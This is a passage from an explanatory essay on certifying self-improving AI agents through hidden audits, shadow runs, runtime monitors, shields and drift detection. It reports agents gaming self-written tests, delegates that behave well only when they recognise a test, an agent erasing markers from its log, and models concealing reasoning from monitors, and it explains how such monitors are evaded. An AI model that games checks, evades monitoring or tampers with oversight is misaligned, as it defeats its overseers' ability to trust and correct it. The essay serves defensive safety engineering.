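The problem is worse when an agent also writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let language models improve programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers measured the real game scores separately and hid them from the model.

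GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games. But its Pong program lost by the maximum of 21 points, and its Seaquest program scored 0, while random play scores 68. Guo and colleagues stress that this doesn't require deliberate cheating. A model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake into both its program and its test.

They also prove a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent. Let D be the largest difference between the probability of an observable event under good changes and its probability under harmful ones. The chance of rejecting a good change plus the chance of accepting a harmful one is then at least 1 − D. If D is 0.1, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for deciding by coin toss.

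The remedy they tested is a hidden audit. A fixed program outside the agent's control plays the game with the old and the new version, and the agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. These are the average final scores in Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5:

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
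|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The hidden audit did at least as well as every alternative for all six models. Each average covers only three runs, which often differed widely, so the exact sizes of the gains are unreliable. An office's equivalent of the hidden audit would be a few hundred invoices whose correct treatment the delegate never sees.

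The audit also accepts a version that is worse than its predecessor, within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, ten such steps could reduce a score to 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its starting value. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Jean Feng and others on this kind of slow decline in medical prediction software, where it is called bio-creep. A lasting record of the best version so far would help, because the office could compare each candidate with that version as well as with its predecessor.

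### Same score, different side effects

Even an honestly run outside test can miss the harm. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses small grid worlds in which a program has to reach a goal without causing damage on the way. In one, four updated versions of the program all reached the goal in five steps with a reward of 50, but two of them knocked the sushi off a conveyor belt while the other two left it undisturbed. A gate that checks only the reward and the number of steps must treat all four alike, whatever its threshold.

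DoppelVet, their method, brings in further evidence before the gate decides:

1. It searches for an alternative update with exactly the same test results as the candidate but visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both from the same starting point.
3. A language model compares the two records and judges whether the candidate is riskier. It does this twice, with the order reversed, because such models can favour whichever record comes first.
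4. The gate installs the candidate, rejects it or abstains. If the search finds no suitable alternative, it abstains and leaves the system unchanged.

Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of updates. Safety got worse at some point in 141 runs (30.39%) with the original gate and in 2 runs (0.43%) with DoppelVet. DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the opportunities for a safe update. With a competing method, in which several critics judged each candidate on its own, safety got worse in 6.68% of runs, so the direct comparison seems to matter.

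These worlds are small enough for a computer to try every possible program. The improvement was much smaller when Duan and colleagues used the method to choose notes for customer-service agents. The agents broke the rules in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Duan and colleagues also warn that preferring one update to another does not certify either of them. If every available note encourages unjustified refunds, the method still selects the one that encourages them least.

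### When the delegate recognizes the test

All these gates assume that a delegate behaves the same way in a test as it would at work. If it can tell test invoices from real ones, its performance on test invoices is no longer a sample of its performance on real ones, and the certificate doesn't cover its real payments. Deckenbach and colleagues' experiment with texts about safety evaluations shows that this worry is reasonable.

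Suppose one delegate always tries to pay what the office owes, while another does so only when it recognizes a test. If the second delegate recognizes every test, both produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so D in Guo and colleagues' inequality is 0. An office that was 90% sure of having the loyal delegate would still be 90% sure after the delegate passed a thousand tests. A larger sample or a smaller error budget would not change this.

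Tests become informative again if the delegate sometimes fails to recognize them. If it mistakes one test in ten for real work and cheats each time it does, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent tests. But if it cheats on only one in a thousand of the invoices it believes to be real, each test has a 0.01% chance of catching it, and it has about a 90% chance of passing a thousand tests. The tests may also not be independent, since a single fake bank address in the test system could allow the delegate to recognize all of them.

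The office can use a shadow run to make it much harder for the new version to recognize a test. The old and new versions both receive every real invoice, and a switch that neither can see determines whose instruction reaches the bank. When the job is a single payment instruction per invoice, the new version has almost no evidence that it is being tested. In longer jobs, it may be able to tell because nobody answers its emails.

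A shadow run still covers only the situations that come up while it lasts. Suppose a delegate would empty the account if somebody lifted the daily limit. While the limit is in place, it may make the same payments as a loyal delegate, even if it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. A gate that compares payments will then accept both.

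## What can runtime monitoring add?

While the daily limit in this example is in force, the disloyal delegate can't empty the account, even if no test has revealed what it would do without the limit. A program that enforces such a limit is a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a running system and can block or replace its actions. A monitor checks every action of whatever version is running, whereas an update gate checks each new version once, on a sample.

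SEVerA's guarded calls are simple monitors that check one output at a time. Monitoring aircraft and cars is harder, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later.

### Why the proof can ignore the pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, whether or not the pilot was conscious, and intervene while a pull-up could still prevent the crash.

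The same arrangement works if a neural network flies the aircraft. The proof allows for any command the network might issue, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the network. They add that such a monitor should increase confidence in a system but doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

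### Thirty-six metres

Suppose a car controlled by a learned driver is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback is full braking, which slows it at 6 m/s².

1. Until the next check, the worst the driver can do is accelerate fully. The car then covers 20 · 0.1 + ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s.
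2. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 · 6) = 34.00 metres.
3. The monitor therefore lets the driver act only if at least 36.01 metres are clear. Otherwise it brakes.

If the driver passes one check, the car will still have enough room to stop when the next check comes, whatever the driver does in between. If the driver fails that next check, the monitor brakes and the car stops before the wall. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the wall. This holds even if the network retrains itself between checks.

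Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that keeps acting while a check is running always has an uncertified window. Here the window lasts 0.1 seconds, and the monitor allows for it by requiring extra distance. Braking at once from 20 m/s would take 33.3 metres, and the window adds 2.7 metres. With one check per second, the required distance would grow to about 61 metres.

The monitor has to intervene long before anything bad happens. As Hobbs and colleagues note, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. So the monitor must keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the fallback still works.

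Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. The monitor predicts the next state under the main controller's command, passes the command on if that state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup controller's command. For a complicated machine, simulating the fallback manoeuvre from its present position is often easier than computing all safe states in advance, but the simulation becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

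The monitor's guarantee depends on the brakes performing as assumed. On a wet road that halves braking to 3 m/s², a car with 36.01 metres of clear road could still hit the wall at 14 m/s. The engineers can assume the worst road from the start, but the monitor will then require 70 metres in dry weather too. The guarantee can hold however the driver changes, but only if the environment matches the proof's assumptions.

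### Shielding a learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies runtime monitoring to systems that learn by trial and error. Its monitor, called a shield, is computed from a written specification and a rough model of the environment.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and between one and two flow in while a valve is open. After each switch the valve has to keep its position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner's task is to save energy, although nobody has told it how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield comes from a game between the valve and the environment:

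1. Mark every situation in which a rule is already broken as lost.
2. Mark every situation from which the environment can force a lost one, whatever the valve does.
3. Repeat this until there are no new situations to mark.
4. Forbid every action that could lead to a marked situation.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow add six litres, which could fill a tank that already holds 94. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, since up to three can drain away after the valve closes. Between these limits, the shield does not restrict the learner's actions.

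Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never interferes unnecessarily. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation that no later action can prevent. But if the real environment doesn't fit the model, the guarantee lapses. For example, if a faulty valve lets in three litres per second, the tank can overflow even though the shield works as proved.

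The shield also has to stay in place after training. When the learner proposes a forbidden action, the shield substitutes a permitted one. If the learner receives the reward for the substitute, it has no reason to stop proposing forbidden actions. An office could end up with a delegate that would empty the account if somebody lifted the limit, because the limit corrected every excessive payment during training and the delegate never had to learn to restrict payments itself.

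### What a monitor can enforce

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and every violation shows in a finite record. For example, once the delegate has paid out €21,000 in a day, the record shows that it has broken the €20,000 limit, and no later action can change that. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the payment of every valid invoice. No finite record can show a violation of this property, because the payment might still come later.

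Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that can only watch a system and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Stopping the system ends the record of its run, so every record the monitor has allowed must be acceptable even if nothing more happens. A run that breaks the rule must also be recognizable as such after finitely many steps, because otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to stop it. Together, these two conditions define a safety property.

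In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the customer has received the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

Monitors that work by stopping the delegate can't enforce some safety properties either. "Pay every valid invoice within thirty days" is a safety property, because a breach can be detected on day 31. But stopping the delegate would only make the breach certain, since the deadline would still pass. Schneider makes the same point about a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource.

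*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors which can hold actions back and insert others can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Security researchers had commonly believed that no monitor could do this, whatever it did about a violation. Suppose the office requires a written reason for every payment, and the delegate usually pays first and writes the reason afterwards. A monitor that can only stop the delegate has to block the payment, because the record would break the rule if it ended with a payment and no reason. An editing monitor can report the payment to the delegate as done, but hold it until the delegate writes the reason and then release both together, so the office never makes a payment without a reason.

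This method enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when its record so far is acceptable infinitely often, even if it is unacceptable in between. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties. They don't include the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it takes, if the program may always take another resource before releasing the previous one.

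Holding back an action works only if the rest of the task can proceed without it. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. An editing monitor could in principle enforce the thirty-day rule by paying overdue invoices itself, but it would have to determine which invoices are valid, which is the delegate's job.

### Goals don't appear in the record

Schneider also excludes policies that compare one run with other possible runs. Suppose the office forbids its delegate to reveal one supplier's prices to another. Even a harmless-looking sentence reveals them if the delegate would have written something else had the prices been different. The record of a single run contains only the sentence the delegate wrote, so it can't show whether other prices would have changed that sentence.

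A guarantee about a delegate's goals also depends partly on what the delegate would do in situations that haven't come up. A monitor that judges by the record therefore can't tell a loyal delegate from a disloyal one that makes the same payments, even if the monitor is far more intelligent than either.

### Four things that have to hold

The guarantee from runtime monitoring needs a written property, as every guarantee by construction does. Like the clip on payments, it holds however training changes the weights, but only if the monitor and its surroundings meet certain requirements.

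The monitor has to detect every relevant action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the payments delegate, the most obvious way to bypass the guard is to log in to the bank directly, and keeping the bank password with the guard prevents that.

The delegate must also be unable to alter the monitor, which is harder to arrange when the delegate improves the software around its model. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, call this software the harness and include sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs in it. Under their definition, a self-improving agent may revise anything in the harness except the final assessment of its results. An office that followed this definition literally would let the delegate edit its own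 permissions. Wei and colleagues therefore call for independent safeguards on an agent's privileges and consequential actions. Without them, an agent can interfere with its own monitoring, as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers from its log.

Finally, the monitor needs a fallback that is safe in every situation where it might have to take over. The car can brake, and Hobbs and colleagues describe equivalents for vehicles that can't stop, such as an aeroplane flying in circles or a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit.

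### What is the fallback for a negotiator?

The payments delegate also has a reasonable fallback, since an invoice can usually wait a few days for a clerk. A delegate negotiating next year's supply contract may not have one. If the supplier's offer expires at midnight and the monitor blocks the delegate's reply at eleven, the office has no safe fallback comparable to the brakes. Staying silent loses the offer, and accepting it binds the office to terms that nobody has approved.

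The office can create a fallback in advance by agreeing with the supplier that no terms are binding until a manager signs, and that either side may ask for a two-day pause. Pausing is then safe as long as the supplier keeps to the agreement, and the proof has to include this condition among its assumptions about the environment.

Handing over to a person takes time, which corresponds to the car's stopping distance. If a manager needs two days to understand the state of the talks, the monitor has to intervene at least two days before the office loses its last chance to avoid a bad deal. When that happens depends on the worst that the other side could do in the meantime. Somebody can measure this worst case for the car, where it was an acceleration of 2 m/s², but nobody has a comparable figure for a negotiation.

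A delegate that governs is even harder to stop safely. If it distributes a hospital's budget, stopping payments may kill patients within hours. A caretaker rule, such as repeating last month's payments, is safe only for a limited time, like the aeroplane circling until its fuel runs out. The rule also fails in an epidemic, when the hospital's needs differ from last month's.

Even a good fallback at each moment may not be enough. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters for vehicles mainly check things like collisions and road boundaries. Its framework instead checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission within its remaining budget. The hospital's delegate could likewise respect every spending rule in spring and leave too little money for salaries in autumn. A monitor can prevent this if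 somebody writes down the autumn obligations, but much of what a hospital will need isn't known in spring.

### Rules for language-model agents

A monitor for a language-model agent usually sits between the model and its tools. It checks each proposed action against a set of rules and a record of the agent's earlier actions. One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and a monitor needs only one bit of memory to enforce it. The office could adapt this rule so that a delegate that has read an outside email must ask a clerk before changing a supplier's bank details.

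Such rules are easy to add because, if every monitor can only stop the agent, several can run together and enforce all their rules. By contrast, the two modules that each stayed within a daily limit exceeded it together.

Agent-C, the hand-built agent in the customer-service tests, worked this way and broke no rules.

Finding rules that fit is harder. A payments delegate reads outside emails every day, so under the rule above it would almost always need a clerk for a change of bank details. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who argue that this is a general problem with attacks that manipulate an agent's working context. They argue that fixed policies either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. They also found that classifiers trained to recognize planted instructions did little better than chance on these attacks.

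### Monitors that are themselves learned

When nobody can write the rule down, the office can train a monitor or ask a second language model to judge each action. This could catch the former supplier's invoice for work it never did, even though the invoice satisfies every written rule. But the judgement comes from a trained network, so the office can judge its reliability only from test results.

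Suppose such a monitor catches 90% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 10 payments in 10,000 are bad, it raises 9 justified alarms and about 100 false ones, so the clerk finds a real problem in roughly one alarm out of twelve. Retries also make it more likely that a bad payment gets through. A guarded call with an exact checker can let the model try five times without any risk, because the checker rejects every bad output. With this learned checker, if misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five bad attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

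Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a learned monitor can read this text as well as the actions. The text may reveal an intention that is not apparent from the action. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, and then continued. A monitor that read this sentence in time could have stopped the agent without a rule about that particular exploit. Such reasoning gives an office more direct evidence about its delegate's goals than a list of payments does.

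A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as the model keeps writing down what actually guides it, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. Großmann cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues for the claims that reading the reasoning helps detect hidden misbehaviour and that training a model against such a monitor can encourage concealment. Kale and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being observed. A model can leave the revealing part out of its text or express it in a form the monitor doesn't recognize.

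If blocked actions lower a delegate's ratings and it keeps learning from those ratings, the office is unintentionally training it against the monitor. A shield's guarantee still holds, because its proof covers any action the learner proposes. But the learned monitor's 90% catch rate was measured on an earlier version of the delegate and may no longer hold.

Großmann concludes that monitoring can't reliably detect harm. The theorem he cites from Ball and colleagues (2026) supports this in the worst case, because they construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Filters may still be useful on the models that offices run. A monitor that stops nine out of ten bad payments is worth having, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee.

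### False alarms and delay

Some changes in a delegate's behavior don't show in any single action. If a delegate used to get 2% of its payments wrong and now gets 5% wrong, it may be making the same ordinary mistakes more often. A drift detector checks for such changes in the overall pattern of actions.

Suppose a clerk checks 50 randomly chosen payments each week and raises an alarm when the number of errors reaches a threshold. The binomial distribution gives the following averages:

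| Errors needed for an alarm | Time between false alarms at a 2% error rate | Time to detect a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 4 | 56 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 5 | 6 years | 9.7 weeks |
| 6 | 40 years | 26 weeks |

At 500 invoices a month, a delay of 9.7 weeks means about 33 wrong payments more than usual.

The clerk can do better by carrying evidence over from week to week. In a standard method called CUSUM, each wrong payment adds ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92 to a running total, and each correct one subtracts ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.03, but never takes the total below zero. The clerk raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Once the error rate rises to 5%, the total grows by about 0.0163 per payment on average. Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer, because the time between them grows exponentially with the threshold. It also delays detection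 by 2.3/0.0163, or about 140 checked payments, which is nearly three weeks at 50 a week.

The delay matters more when the office can't undo what happens in the meantime. It can usually recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier, but a fraudster may have moved the money on within an hour, so an alarm two weeks later would come too late to recover it. A drift detector also needs several errors before it can raise an alarm, so it doesn't protect against a single disastrous act.

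The office can gain time by holding payments back, as an editing monitor does. If the clerk checks payments when the delegate proposes them and the bank receives them only shortly before they are due, a thirty-day term leaves enough time for the 2.2 weeks in the first row of the table. The office could then cancel most of the wrong payments before any money leaves the account. It would have to accept a false alarm about once a quarter, and the arrangement doesn't work for actions that must happen immediately.

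### Who supervises the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no supervisor can fully restore the guarantees that learning and self-modification weaken. A supervisor weaker than the delegate can inspect only part of the delegate's behaviour, and some change will break the required property in the part it doesn't inspect. A supervisor that could judge all of the delegate's behaviour would itself have to be a general, self-modifying AI, and nobody could certify that it would remain reliable. Adding a second supervisor to monitor the first would raise the same problem.

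The argument about weak supervisors doesn't apply to a guard that checks every payment. Gumbau Mezquita's proof constructs a system that behaves well on every input a verifier inspects and badly on one it doesn't. This works against a verifier that must judge the system from a finite sample. A guard between the delegate and the bank adds each payment to the day's total when the delegate proposes it and compares the result with a limit, so it doesn't need to predict what the delegate will do with an untested invoice. The guard can do this arithmetic however intelligent the delegate is.

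He does list shielding among the possible ways out, but says that it takes away some of the agent's freedom to act. For a daily limit this loss seems small, because the delegate loses only the payments above €20,000.

His case against strong supervisors assumes that they modify themselves in a way that sometimes breaks them. But an office can freeze its supervisor, and a frozen program can be verifiable even if it is written in a powerful language. The seL4 kernel, for example, is written in C, which can express any computation, and its builders proved it correct.

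The regress is more serious when the property is broad. Großmann cites a result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. A supervisor meant to notice the former supplier's false invoice also needs much the same judgement as the delegate. It will probably be another language model, which comes without a proof for the same reasons.

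Such a supervisor may still help if it makes different mistakes from the delegate. If the delegate accepts 5% of false invoices and the supervisor independently misses 10% of those, only 0.5% get through. If both models learned from similar data and overlook the same tricks, the combined rate could be close to 5%. The office can estimate the combined rate by sending both models false invoices of its own, but only for the kinds of false invoice it has thought of.
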